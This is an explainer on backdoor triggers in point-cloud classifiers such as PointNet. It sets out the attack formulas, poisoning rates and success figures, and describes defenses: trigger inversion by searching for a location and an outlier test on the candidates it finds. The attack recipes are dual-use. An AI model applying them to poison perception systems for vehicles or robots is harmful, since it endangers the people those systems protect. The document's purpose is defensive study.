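# Detecting and reverse-engineering backdoor triggers in point-cloud networks

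## Point-cloud classifiers, their backdoors and what a defender can inspect

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in three-dimensional space. Point clouds come from laser scanners (LiDAR), depth cameras and stereo reconstruction, and self-driving cars and robots rely on them to identify their surroundings. Each point has three coordinates and, in some data sets, further values such as the direction the surface faces at that point (its normal) or the strength of the returning laser pulse (its reflection intensity). A point-cloud classifier is a neural network that takes the whole set as input and outputs one label, such as "chair" or "pedestrian".

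A backdoor is a hidden association in such a network between a trigger, which is a particular change to the input, and a class chosen by an attacker. The network outputs that class when the trigger is present and otherwise performs as its owner expects. Attackers usually create the association by poisoning, which means adding mislabeled examples that contain the trigger to the training data. Backdoors in image classifiers came first, and in spring 2021 two research groups extended the idea to point clouds, each describing its attack as the first of its kind. These backdoors are hard to defend against because almost any change to a set of points can serve as a trigger, and the defender doesn't know which one to look for.

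### How PointNet labels a set of points

Nearly all experiments on point-cloud backdoors use PointNet or networks derived from it. PointNet, introduced in *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016), was designed to read raw coordinates, whereas earlier systems first converted the cloud into a grid of small cubes or a set of rendered images. The difficulty is that a file must list the points in some order, but that order is meaningless, so the network must give the same label for every possible ordering.

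PointNet starts with a small network *h*, a multilayer perceptron with layers of 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 units. It processes each point on its own, with the same weights for every point, and turns the coordinates into 1,024 numbers. Max pooling then goes through these numbers column by column and keeps only the largest value that any point has produced. The result is a single list of 1,024 numbers, the global feature, which no reordering of the points can alter. A classifier *γ*, with layers of 512 and 256 units, converts the global feature into one score per class. In one line:

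$$f(\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}) = \gamma\big(\max_{i}\, h(x_i)\big)$$

The full version adds two small alignment networks, each of which predicts a matrix from the whole cloud. The first matrix brings the points into a standard pose, and the second, applied deeper in the network, does the same for their features.

Qi and colleagues tested PointNet on ModelNet40, which is still the main benchmark for point-cloud classifiers and for research on their backdoors. It holds 12,311 computer-drawn models of man-made objects in 40 classes, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. They sampled 1,024 points from the surface of each model and scaled them to fit a unit sphere, as most later papers also did. Max pooling gave 87.1% accuracy, against 83.8% for averaging and 45.0% for a plain perceptron that received the points in sorted order. With the alignment networks, PointNet reached 89.2%.

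Each pooled value comes from a single point, so at most 1,024 points (the critical points) determine the label. Max pooling also matters for backdoors. Let *u(X)* be the global feature of a cloud *X*, and suppose someone adds a set of points *V*. Ignoring the alignment networks, each column of the new global feature is the larger of the values in *u(X)* and *u(V)*. If *V* is in the same place in every cloud, *u(V)* is constant and sets the same lower bound on the global feature of a chair, a car or a lamp. *γ* can learn to associate this constant with a label, whereas points that move with the shape don't provide one.

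PointNet processes each point separately, so it doesn't capture local structure. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) chooses well-spread centers, groups the points in a ball around each center, runs a small PointNet on every ball, and repeats the procedure on the resulting summaries. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduces DGCNN, which links each point to its nearest neighbors, computes features from the point's position and the offsets to those neighbors, and recomputes the links at every layer based on distance in feature space. Designers also give these networks inputs besides coordinates, such as surface normals. PointNet++ scored 90.7% on ModelNet40 from coordinates alone and 91.9% with normals and a denser sampling of 5,000 points. The gain is modest, but it gives designers a reason to include normals, and an attacker can place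 a trigger in them.

### Who poisons the data, and how success is measured

*A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard situation. A developer gathers training scans from many contributors, one of whom is hostile. This attacker takes point clouds of one class (the source class), implants the trigger, relabels them as another class (the target class) and submits them. The developer notices nothing and trains as usual. In the paper's example, the source class is pedestrian, the target class is car and the trigger is a ball. The deployed network then labels a pedestrian carrying the ball as a car. The attacker doesn't know the network's architecture or the other contributors' data, and needs only a separate collection of similar objects to train a stand-in network and tune the trigger.

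*PointBA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies the broader all-to-one attack, in which the trigger makes the classifier assign objects of every class to a single target class. Most later attacks are also all-to-one.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test objects that the backdoored network labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test objects that the network assigns to the target class. With *G* for the operation that implants the trigger and *t* for the target class,

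$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_X\,[\,f(G(X)) = t\,]$$

Papers differ in which objects *X* they include in the average. Xiang and colleagues use only the source class. Li and colleagues' formula, taken literally, covers the whole data distribution, including objects already in the target class, which a clean network would label *t* anyway. With forty classes, including these objects makes little difference, but a source-class ASR and an all-to-one ASR still measure different things, so comparing them is not a valid way to rank attacks.

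Attackers care about clean accuracy because a drop would reveal the poisoning in ordinary validation, but it rarely drops by much. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five attacks on ModelNet40. Averaged over four architectures, clean networks scored 89.73% and backdoored ones between 88.70% and 89.82%, a difference that a developer would easily attribute to chance. Attackers also need to poison only a small share of the training set. Experiments typically alter 5% or 10% of it, and the attack of Feng and colleagues still reached an ASR of 96.27% on PointNet++ at 2.5%.

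Most of this work assumes that the attacker can change labels. A developer who rechecks labels by hand might spot a lamp labeled as a chair, so Li and colleagues also built a clean-label attack, which alters only objects of the target class and keeps their correct labels. It is stealthier but much weaker, with a success rate of around 50%, compared with over 95% for their ordinary attack.

Some attackers can train the network as well as poison its data. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifier in Graph Spectral Domain*, Fan, He and colleagues (2024) train the network themselves, alternating between updates to the trigger and updates to the network. Feng and colleagues do the same. Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, regard the need for this control as a practical weakness. It is one when the developer collects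 the data and trains the network in-house. But anyone who downloads a trained network or pays someone else to train it faces this kind of attacker and never sees the poisoned data.

Some backdoors are planted for legitimate reasons. *Information Blackhole* (2026), which extends backdoor research to networks that reconstruct shapes, lists recent work on clean-label backdoors that serve as watermarks, letting the owner of a data set verify that someone trained on it. A defender who recovers a trigger from a model therefore has evidence that someone planted a backdoor, but needs more context to tell whether the intent was malicious.

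### The families of triggers

Li and colleagues wrote the two earliest kinds of trigger as a single formula. Take the cloud as a matrix *X* with one row per point. Then

$$G(X) = (I - \mathrm{Diag}(\delta))\,XA + \mathrm{Diag}(\delta)\,B$$

where *A* is a 3×3 matrix that transforms every point, *B* is a set of foreign points, and *δ* is a list of zeros and ones that marks the rows where a foreign point takes the place of an original one. If *A* is the identity matrix, the trigger consists of foreign points only. If *δ* is zero throughout, it consists of the transformation only.

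**Inserted points.** The attack of Xiang and colleagues, which *CloudFort* (2024) and other later papers abbreviate to PCBA, adds a small cluster to the cloud:

$$G(X) = X \cup V, \qquad V = \{\,u_j + c \;:\; j = 1,\dots,n'\,\}$$

The vector *c* gives the location of the cluster, and the set *U* of vectors *u<sub>j</sub>* gives its local shape, for example points on a small sphere. The attacker chooses *c* with the help of the stand-in network, and chooses *U* so that its points are about as dense as the object's and filters for unusual density don't remove them. Xiang and colleagues reached success rates of at least 87% on every network they tried. They found that the location mostly decides whether the attack works, while the local shape matters mainly for evading anomaly detectors. This helps a defender, because the location has only three unknown coordinates, whereas the local shape has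 three for every inserted point.

PointBA-I, the "interaction" trigger of Li and colleagues, places a foreign object, such as a small ball, near the target. It replaces a random selection of at most 5% of the original points with points on the ball, so the total stays the same. Replacing points instead of adding them makes little difference in what follows, because both attacks leave a cluster of foreign points in the cloud, so both count as inserted-point triggers.

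**Rotation.** Geometric triggers move existing points and add none. The simplest is PointBA-O, the "orientation" trigger of Li and colleagues, *G(X) = XA*, where *A* is a rotation matrix. A rotation of about 5° around the *z*-axis is enough. *Be Careful with Rotation* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2022) presents NRBdoor, which multiplies every point by *R<sub>n</sub> = N + I*, the identity matrix plus a little noise. This matrix is not an exact rotation and may also shear or stretch the object slightly, much as an imperfectly calibrated sensor would. NRBdoor also works on meshes, because it leaves the connections between points intact.

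**Local deformation.** Two cheap preprocessing steps, the removal of outlying points and random rotation of the training data, weaken inserted-point and rotation triggers respectively, and Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, designed their attack, IRBA, to survive both. It spreads a few anchor points *a<sub>j</sub>* over the object. Around each anchor it rotates and rescales the whole cloud by fixed matrices *R* and *S*, which would carry a point *x* to

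$$T(x,a_j) = RS\,(x-a_j) + a_j$$

Each point then moves to a weighted average of these destinations, in which near anchors count for more than distant ones:

$$G(x) = \frac{\sum_j K(x,a_j)\,T(x,a_j)}{\sum_j K(x,a_j)}, \qquad K(x,a_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-a_j\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The parameter *h* sets how quickly an anchor's influence fades. The result is a smooth, nonlinear warp. *R*, *S* and *h* are the same for all poisoned samples, but the anchors depend on the object, so no single displacement recurs across samples.

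iBA (Bian, Tian and Liu, 2024) uses the imperfections left by an autoencoder as its trigger. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input, here to 512 numbers, and then rebuilds it. This one rebuilds every object by folding a flat grid of 32 by 32 points, which leaves faint grid-like textures and distortions. iBA fits the division between inserted and moved points badly, because the decoder replaces the whole cloud with 1,024 new points close to the old surface, and none of them corresponds to a particular input point. A defender therefore has to treat every point as altered by the attacker.

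**Spectral perturbation.** A spectral trigger treats the coordinates as a signal on a graph. One links every point to its nearest neighbors and forms the graph Laplacian *L = D − A*, where *A* now records the links and *D* the number of links at each point. The eigenvectors of *L*, as columns of a matrix *Φ*, play the part of sine waves in ordinary frequency analysis: those with small eigenvalues describe the coarse outline, those with large eigenvalues the fine detail. The attacker converts the coordinates *S* into frequency components, adds a fixed perturbation *ξ*, and converts back:

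$$S' = \Phi\,(\Phi^{\top} S + \xi) = S + \Phi\,\xi$$

On the right-hand side, the perturbation *ξ* is the same in every sample, but *Φ* comes from the object's own graph, so the movement of the points in space, *Φξ*, changes from object to object. This family is therefore awkward for defenders, because there is no shared displacement to find in ordinary coordinates.

IBAPC (Fan et al., 2024) perturbs the spectrum of the whole shape and needs a *ξ* of 1,024 × 3 numbers. SPBA (Feng et al.) cuts the cloud into 32 overlapping patches of 32 points each. It picks the 16 patches where curvature varies most, because changes are harder to notice there, and applies the same *ξ* of 32 × 3 numbers to each. On average, this moves 452 of the 1,024 points.

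**Feature shift.** SRBA, the attack of Ning and colleagues, leaves the geometry unchanged. For a point with position *p* and extra values *f*, the trigger changes *(p, f)* to *(p, g(f + s))*. It does this to a spread-out subset of the points. The same shift *s* applies to all of them, and *g* keeps the result within the usual range. Ning and colleagues used surface normals on ModelNet40 and reflection intensity on KITTI, a collection of street scenes from a car-mounted LiDAR, and report success rates above 94% throughout. A rendering of the points looks the same before and after, but a network that takes only coordinates cannot carry such a backdoor.

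Feng and colleagues compared five of these attacks. The Chamfer distance in the table is the average distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, summed over both directions. For the last column, 20 computer science students and graduates rated how likely a sample was to have been modified, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 5.

| Attack | Trigger | Average ASR on ModelNet40 | Chamfer distance × 1,000 | Suspicion of human viewers |
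|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointBA-I | inserted ball | 98.43% | 4.08 | 4.79 |
| PointBA-O | rotation by 10° | 95.69% | 5.31 | 3.33 |
| IRBA | local deformation | 94.09% | 18.54 | 4.05 |
| IBAPC | spectral, whole shape | 94.80% | 1.52 | 2.76 |
| SPBA | spectral, patches | 97.58% | 1.08 | 1.53 |

SPBA is the least conspicuous attack on both measures, but the team that took the measurements also designed it, so the exact ranking warrants some caution. The disagreement between the two measures is more informative. Rotation changes the cloud more than the inserted ball does by Chamfer distance, yet viewers found it far less suspicious, presumably because a rotated chair still looks like a chair with nothing added to it. Neither measures how easily an algorithm finds the trigger.

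All of these figures come from clean, computer-drawn shapes. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that ModelNet40 has little of the noise and uneven density of real scans, and that they tested their trigger only digitally. Inserted points are the easiest trigger to reproduce physically, because a person can add them to a scan by holding a ball.

### Three positions of the defender

What a defender can do about any of this depends on what the defender holds.

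Someone who receives a finished network often has only the network and a handful of clean samples. This is enough for trigger inversion, in which the defender optimizes a change to the clean samples until the network misclassifies many of them, then judges whether the change looks planted. The defender usually needs the weights, because gradients guide the search, but doesn't need a poisoned sample and can test the network before it is deployed. The defender must also guess the trigger's form, because a search over cluster locations can find only clusters.

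A defender who operates the network can instead monitor incoming inputs. Ning and colleagues explain that PointCRT corrupts an input to varying degrees and checks whether the prediction changes. The method relies on the assumption that a trigger keeps the prediction at the target class under corruption that would change an ordinary object's label. STRIP, adapted from image classification, superimposes clean samples on the input and relies on the same assumption. *CloudFort* divides the cloud into spatial parts and combines several predictions, and another approach reconstructs the input to remove the trigger. None of these methods needs the training data, and the tests that compare predicted labels don't need the weights either. However, PointCRT passes its results to a second, nonlinear classifier, which needs its own training examples. The main limitation of monitoring inputs is that it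 cannot detect a backdoor until someone presents a triggered object.

The developer who trained the network has the training set, including the poisoned samples. Spectral signatures, a method unrelated to spectral triggers, uses differences between the hidden features of clean and poisoned samples to find the poisoned ones. FLARE collects abnormal activations from all hidden layers, splits the samples into two clusters and treats the more stable cluster as poisoned. Both methods require the training samples and access to the internal activations of a network trained on them. The developer can then remove the flagged samples and retrain. Someone who buys only the finished network can't use either method because they don't have the training set.

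Saliency methods span the three positions. They compute which points of an input contribute most to the prediction, so they need the weights and at least one input that carries the trigger, from any source. Fan and colleagues built a defense of this kind alongside NRBdoor in 2022 and noted that they had no existing baseline for 3D shapes to compare it with.

### Reading a detector's scores

A detector of poisoned samples normally gives each input a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well these scores separate poisoned samples from clean ones, without requiring a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Many papers multiply it by 100.

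F1 judges the alarms at one particular threshold. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, which some papers call the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned samples that set off an alarm. F1 combines the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and is high only if both are.

Unlike the AUC, F1 depends on how common poisoned samples are in the test set. For example, a detector might catch 90% of poisoned inputs and raise a false alarm on 5% of clean ones. In an experiment with 1,000 inputs of each kind, it would raise 900 correct alarms and 50 false ones, for a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. On a vehicle where one input in a thousand carries a trigger, 100,000 inputs would include 100 poisoned ones. The same detector would catch 90 of them and raise 4,995 false alarms, for a precision below 2%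 and an F1 of about 0.03.

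## Searching a trained model for the location of an inserted trigger

Trigger inversion began with images. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, described a trigger as a pattern *Δ* of pixel colors and a mask *m* that sets how far the pattern replaces the image *x* at each pixel:

$$A(x,m,\Delta)_{i,j} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j}$$

One method takes each label in turn and optimizes a mask and pattern until over 99% of clean images receive that label, with a penalty on the sum of the mask's entries. A backdoor is a shortcut to the attacker's label, so that label should need a much smaller mask than the others. An outlier test on the mask sizes identifies it. In experiments, the test flagged all six backdoored networks and none of the clean ones. The recovered trigger was often a trimmed copy of the original. For a network that reads traffic signs, the recovered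 mask summed to 14.71, against 16 for the attacker's white square, and lay in the same corner. For a face recognition network with a different kind of backdoor, it summed to 311, against 3,481 for the original, and lay elsewhere in the image. Inversion therefore finds a small change that exploits the backdoor, but not necessarily the one the attacker planted.

Neural Cleanse favors small patches because it penalizes the size of the mask, so it misses the trigger in *Checkerboard* (2026), a faint pattern across the whole image. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on versions of the image-and-text model CLIP and found triggers with success rates of about 99% or more for every class, whether or not the model had a backdoor. A recovered trigger that works is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless the defender also considers its relative size.

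### Why a mask has no counterpart in a point set

Pixel (3, 5) is the same place in every image, but row 17 of a point cloud is a different place on every chair, and reordering the file changes its place even on the same chair. The general trigger formula of Li and colleagues resembles a mask and a pattern, with *δ* marking the rows to replace and *B* holding the foreign points. But they choose the rows at random, so a defender who recovered *δ* would learn only the number of foreign points, and would still need the useful information, which is where the points in *B* lie.

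Minimum and maximum pixel values limit the search for a trigger pattern in an image, but point coordinates have no such bounds, so an added point could be anywhere in space.

The third difficulty is that many searches have no useful answer. Adding the same small perturbation to a whole class of images can push them into another class even without a backdoor. Point-cloud classifiers resist this better. For many pairs of source and target class, there is no location reasonably near the source objects where adding one point would change most of their labels to the target. When Xiang and colleagues used a clean stand-in network to choose the trigger's location in their 2021 attack paper, they required an added point to raise the average probability of the target class by only 0.02, because demanding more moved the location too far from the object.

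### The ideal problem and a loss that can replace it

The same team published a defense in October 2021, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks against Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues), and presented it at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, in May 2022. The defense replaces the mask and pattern with a single unknown, the location *c* of one added point. The defender has only the trained network and a few clean samples of each class.

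They measure how close a location is to a cloud by the distance to the cloud's nearest point:

$$d(c,X) = \min_{x \in X} \lVert c - x \rVert_2$$

For a source class *s* and a target class *t*, with *D<sub>s</sub>* for the defender's clean samples of class *s*, the ideal search would solve

$$\min_{c \in \mathbb{R}^3} \sum_{X \in D_s} d(c,X) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{X \in D_s} \mathbb{1}\big[f(X \cup \{c\}) = t\big] \ge \pi$$

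The search looks for the location closest to the source objects where adding one point, at the same place in every sample, gives at least a fraction *π* of the source samples the label *t*. It minimizes distance, whereas Neural Cleanse minimizes mask size. If someone planted a backdoor from *s* to *t*, such a location should exist near the source objects, because the attacker put the trigger there. For most other pairs of classes, a point that changes so many labels has to be far away.

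Gradient descent cannot handle this constraint. It counts labels, and the count usually stays the same when *c* moves slightly, so it has no slope to follow. For many pairs, the constraint is also practically impossible to satisfy. Xiang and colleagues deal with both problems by dropping the target class and minimizing a smoother quantity. Let *z<sub>k</sub>* be the network's raw score (logit) for class *k*, before the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The loss for source class *s* is

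$$\ell(c;\lambda) = \sum_{X \in D_s}\Big[z_s(X \cup \{c\}) - \max_{k \ne s} z_k(X \cup \{c\})\Big] + \lambda \sum_{X \in D_s} d(c,X)$$

The bracketed term is a margin that is positive while the correct class scores highest and negative once another class scores higher. Xiang and colleagues use raw scores because probabilities, which are limited to the range 0 to 1, are less smooth to optimize. The second sum penalizes distance, with weight *λ*.

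A low loss doesn't guarantee that enough labels have changed. The margins have no lower limit, so a few samples with very negative margins can make up for several that the network still labels correctly. The algorithm therefore counts the changed labels separately after every step.

Because PointNet uses max pooling, small movements of the added point do not change the margin when that point supplies none of the pooled values, and only the distance penalty moves it. A point that coincides with an existing one has no effect on that cloud's label, so the search cannot succeed by shrinking every distance to zero.

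### One search, step by step

The search for one source class runs as follows.

1. Draw a starting location *c* from a standard normal distribution around the origin, where the objects are centered. Set *λ* to a small number such as 0.00001. The best location so far is "infinity", meaning none.
2. Move *c* one gradient step downhill: *c ← c − η∇ℓ*, where *η* is the step size.
3. Add the new *c* to each sample and compute *ρ*, the share of samples that the network no longer assigns to class *s*.
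4. If *ρ ≥ π*, multiply *λ* by a factor *α* greater than 1, and store *c* if its total distance to the samples is the smallest yet. If *ρ < π*, divide *λ* by *α*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and return the stored location.

Under the rule for *λ*, the penalty is negligible at first, so *c* can settle anywhere that changes enough labels. Each success then increases *λ*, which strengthens the pull toward the objects, until *c* is so close that too many samples regain their correct label. *λ* then shrinks, and *c* can move away again. The algorithm stores only locations that meet the threshold, so it can return the one closest to the objects. If no location meets the threshold, it returns infinity.

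An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the defender has two tiny clouds of the source class:

$$X_1 = \{(0,0,0),\,(0.6,0,0),\,(0,0.8,0)\}, \qquad X_2 = \{(0,0,0),\,(0.5,0.3,0),\,(0,0,0.9)\}$$

A gradient step has moved *c* to (0.6, 0.3, 0). Its distances to the three points of *X*<sub>1</sub> are 0.67, 0.30 and 0.78, so *d(c, X*<sub>1</sub>*)* = 0.30. Its distances to those of *X*<sub>2</sub> are 0.67, 0.10 and 1.12, so *d(c, X*<sub>2</sub>*)* = 0.10. The total is 0.40. Let *λ* = 0.010, *α* = 1.5 and *π* = 0.9, and let the smallest total so far be 0.50.

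If the network mislabels both clouds once they contain *c*, then *ρ* = 1, *λ* rises to 0.015, and the algorithm stores *c* because 0.40 is less than 0.50. If the network mislabels only one, then *ρ* = 0.5, *λ* falls to about 0.0067, and the algorithm doesn't store *c*, even though *c* is closer than the previous best.

Suppose both labels changed. In the next step, the distance penalty pulls *c* toward the nearest point of each cloud with the same force at any distance. The pull is along the second coordinate for *X*<sub>1</sub> and along the first for *X*<sub>2</sub>. With a step size of 0.1, each coordinate shrinks by only 0.1 × 0.015 = 0.0015. After ten more successes in a row, *λ* would be about 0.87, and the same pull would move *c* by almost 0.09 along each coordinate.

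In their experiments on ModelNet40, Xiang and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Clean samples per class | 10, all correctly classified and none used in training |
| Required share of changed labels, *π* | 0.9 |
| Step size, *η* | 0.1 |
| Iterations per search | 3,000 |
| Factor for *λ*, *α* | 1.5 |
| Random restarts | 10, of which they keep the best |

With ten samples, a *π* of 0.9 means nine labels must change. The restarts are a common precaution for losses with many local minima. Xiang and colleagues report that the choice of *π*, step size, number of iterations and *α* is not critical.

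This search closely resembles the one Xiang and colleagues had used as attackers to place the trigger. Both minimize the trigger's average distance to the source samples, with the same rule for *λ*, the same *α* and the same number of iterations and restarts. The attacker runs the search on a clean stand-in network and aims for a slightly higher probability of one target class, whereas the defender runs it on the suspect network and requires nine out of ten labels to change. Testing on these attacks favors the defense, because the attacker has already kept the trigger close to the source samples by the same distance measure the defender uses.

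Attackers have a practical reason to keep the trigger close to the object. A perception system cuts each object out of the scene with a bounding box, so a ball outside the box never reaches the classifier. Within that limit, distance helps the attacker. When Xiang and colleagues tested one pair of classes, the success rate generally rose as they let the trigger move away from the object, although it was already 89% at the closest setting. An attacker who edits files directly, with no scanner or bounding box involved, could place the trigger farther away. The search might still find it, but its distance would look less unusual.

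### One search per source class

Once the search has returned a location *ĉ(s)*, the defender still needs a target class. Xiang and colleagues add a point at *ĉ(s)* to every sample and let the resulting labels vote:

$$\hat t(s) = \arg\max_{k \ne s} \sum_{X \in D_s} \mathbb{1}\big[f(X \cup \{\hat c(s)\}) = k\big]$$

The defender treats the most common wrong label as the suspected target. If a backdoor exists, most samples should receive the attacker's label, even though the defender did not propose it.

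The vote reduces computation because the defender searches once per source class instead of once per ordered pair of classes. With *K* classes, this takes *K* searches instead of *K*(*K* − 1). For the 40 classes of ModelNet40, that is 40 searches instead of 1,560. With ten restarts of 3,000 iterations per search, the total falls from 46.8 million gradient steps to 1.2 million, and each step uses ten clouds. The vote also avoids the many pairs for which no nearby location exists, since the search can settle on whichever wrong class is easiest to reach.

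Neural Cleanse also needs only *K* searches, one per target class, but each looks for a trigger that works on samples of all other classes. This suits an all-to-one attack, but a trigger planted to make the network classify chairs as toilets may not affect lamps. Searching by source class can still find such a trigger.

The ideal constraint required 90% of the samples to receive the same wrong label, but with the shortcut the algorithm accepts any wrong labels. If nine of ten labels change and split four, three and two among three classes, the search counts as a success and the class with four votes wins. A class that naturally resembles the source class can also win the vote if a point near the objects is enough to confuse the two. A recovered location is therefore only a candidate, and the defender needs another statistic to judge whether someone planted a trigger there.

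### Why one point can stand in for the cluster

The attacker inserts a cluster, usually of 32 points, whereas the defender adds one. This is reasonable only if the network responds mainly to where the cluster is. The evidence comes from the attack paper, in which Xiang and colleagues kept the location fixed and changed the shape. They used nine pairs of source and target class, seven from ModelNet40 and two from KITTI, and tried four shapes at the chosen location for each pair:

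- an even sphere, with 32 regularly spaced points and a radius of 0.04
- a random sphere, with 32 points scattered over the surface
- a random ball, with 32 points scattered through the interior as well
- a half sphere with random orientation, like the side of a ball that faces a scanner

Except for the even sphere, they drew new points for every sample and adjusted the size to match the object's density. They trained PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN on each attack. The table gives the average success rate in percent.

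| Shape | PointNet, ModelNet40 | PointNet++, ModelNet40 | DGCNN, ModelNet40 | PointNet, KITTI | PointNet++, KITTI | DGCNN, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even sphere | 94.0 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 92.8 | 95.9 | 96.7 |
| Random sphere | 96.0 | 96.9 | 93.9 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 95.0 |
| Random ball | 94.9 | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 96.4 |
| Half sphere | 96.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 91.2 | 88.6 | 92.8 |

On ModelNet40, the best and worst shapes differ by at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gap overall is 7.3 percentage points, for PointNet++ on KITTI, where the half sphere does worst. The half sphere keeps only about half of the 32 points, so having fewer points may explain this result better than the shape does.

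Changing the location had a larger effect. For the attack that makes the network classify chairs as toilets, Xiang and colleagues kept the even sphere and tried 50 random locations at the same average distance from the chairs as the optimized one. The success rate was 94.0% at the optimized location and 91.0% at the best random one, but it was low at some of the others. This comparison covers only one pair of classes and one shape, so it is much more limited than the evidence in the table.

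These experiments also don't establish everything the defender needs. Xiang and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the four shapes and tested it with the same kind of shape. This shows that a network can learn a backdoor from any of them, but not that a network trained on spheres would react to a half sphere, let alone to one point. The results for random shapes come closer to showing this, because the arrangement of points differed in every training and test sample and only the approximate position and overall form stayed the same.

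Experiments that varied the number of inserted points give further support. Xiang and colleagues used 5 to 40 points in attacks on three pairs of classes, and the success rate was always above 80%. The clouds had 2,048 points before the usual random sampling reduced them to 1,024, so only two or three points of a five-point cluster survived on average. Li and colleagues likewise remark that their inserted object could shrink to a single point. But here too, the networks had trained on the small clusters. No test measured how the response of a network trained on 32 points fell as the cluster shrank to one.

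PointNet's structure suggests why the response might persist when a single point replaces a small sphere of points. Its per-point features change continuously with position, so a point at the sphere's center gets features similar to those of the points on the surface. If the surface points raise certain columns of the pooled features, the center point should raise many of the same columns. This argument is weaker for PointNet++ and DGCNN, whose features also depend on neighboring points, because a lone point has different neighbors from a point in a cluster.

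### What the location leaves unknown

A recovered location is an estimate of where the trigger goes. It doesn't indicate the trigger's shape (a ball, a half sphere or a loose cloud of points), its size or its number of points, so anyone reconstructing the poisoned samples has to guess these.

The recovered location is probably biased toward the object. If one point at the attacker's location changes enough labels, the closest location that does so is no farther from the object than the attacker's, and usually closer. Neural Cleanse trims pixels from the recovered patch for much the same reason.

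The search does not recover the trigger's shape, which matters little to the network in these experiments but can greatly affect how well the trigger works against other defenses. When Xiang and colleagues added a filter that removes points with unusual spacing, the success rate of a sphere of evenly distributed points against PointNet fell to between 2% and 63% on ModelNet40. With the three shapes adjusted to the object's density, the success rate never fell below 81%.

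Some triggers don't have one fixed location. Li and colleagues report that their inserted ball remains very effective when its position and size vary. This could make the defender's search easier if the network learns to respond to a point anywhere in a region, or harder if it learns to recognize the whole ball and ignores single points. The evidence on fixed locations doesn't show which happens.

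A newer attack fits less well with the assumption that shape hardly matters. In *STONE*, Shan, Lian and Wang (2025) poison a network with spheres that differ in center and radius, and assign each configuration its own target class. They report success rates of up to 100%, so the network must distinguish the configurations somehow. If it uses only the center, a search for locations is still suitable, but it keeps only the closest location for each source class and could miss the other targets. A defender could reduce this risk by inspecting the results of all ten restarts instead of only the best. If the radius also matters, a single point cannot distinguish two spheres with the same center, so a defender would have to search for the trigger's size too.

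## Deciding whether a recovered location was planted

The location search usually returns a candidate for every source class, whether or not anyone tampered with the training data. On ModelNet40, the defender can get up to 40 candidate locations, each with a suspected target class, and on a clean network none of them was planted. Xiang and colleagues' 2021 detector therefore ends with a statistical test that scores each candidate and raises an alarm if the highest score is far above what would be expected from the other classes.

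### Weak spots that nobody planted

An intrinsic backdoor is a small change to the input that makes a clean network misclassify most samples of some class. Nobody plants it. It arises in ordinary training because the network learns that certain features indicate a class, and a small piece of input with those features can outweigh the rest of the input. *EX-RAY* (2021) shows one in an image classifier trained on ImageNet photos. A 25 by 25 pixel patch in the corner of a photo makes the network label a hummingbird as a junco, and the patch contains shapes like a junco's eyes and beak.

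Such weak spots are common. In the second round of a competition held by TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on backdoor detection, up to 40% of the 552 clean networks had weak spots that competitors could barely tell from planted backdoors. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, measured how badly these spots mislead a simple test. On ten clean networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, they recovered a trigger for every pair of classes and looked for outliers among the trigger sizes. They had set the test to flag about one clean network in twenty, but it flagged all ten.

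Point clouds have the same problem in a milder form. A point placed where monitors usually have points can supply some of the features the network uses to recognize a monitor. This seldom changes the label, but the search covers every source class and accepts any wrong label, so it has many chances to find an exception. The distance from the source samples, which the search minimizes, doesn't show whether a location is such an exception or a planted trigger.

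### Three quantities and their product

The detector combines distance with two further clues. Let *ĉ* be the location recovered for source class *s*, and *t̂* the class that won the vote. The first two quantities are average distances from *ĉ* to the defender's clean samples, using the same nearest-point distance *d* as the search:

$$r_s = \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{X \in D_s} d(\hat c, X), \qquad r_t = \frac{1}{|D_{\hat t}|}\sum_{X \in D_{\hat t}} d(\hat c, X)$$

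The third, *w*, measures how well *ĉ* agrees with the locations that the search finds when it runs on one sample at a time. The score is

$$r = \frac{w\, r_t}{r_s}$$

A high score suggests a planted trigger.

The attacker puts the trigger close to the source objects, so a small distance to the source samples, *r<sub>s</sub>*, is suspicious. The score has *r<sub>s</sub>* in its denominator so that suspicious classes get high scores. This puts them in the long upper tail of the distribution, where outliers are easier to recognize than when they crowd together near zero.

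The score uses *r<sub>t</sub>*, the distance from the recovered location to the target samples. An intrinsic backdoor works because the added point imitates part of the target class, so it should lie where target objects already have points, which makes *r<sub>t</sub>* small and lowers the score. A planted trigger needn't resemble anything in the target class, because the network learned it from mislabeled examples.

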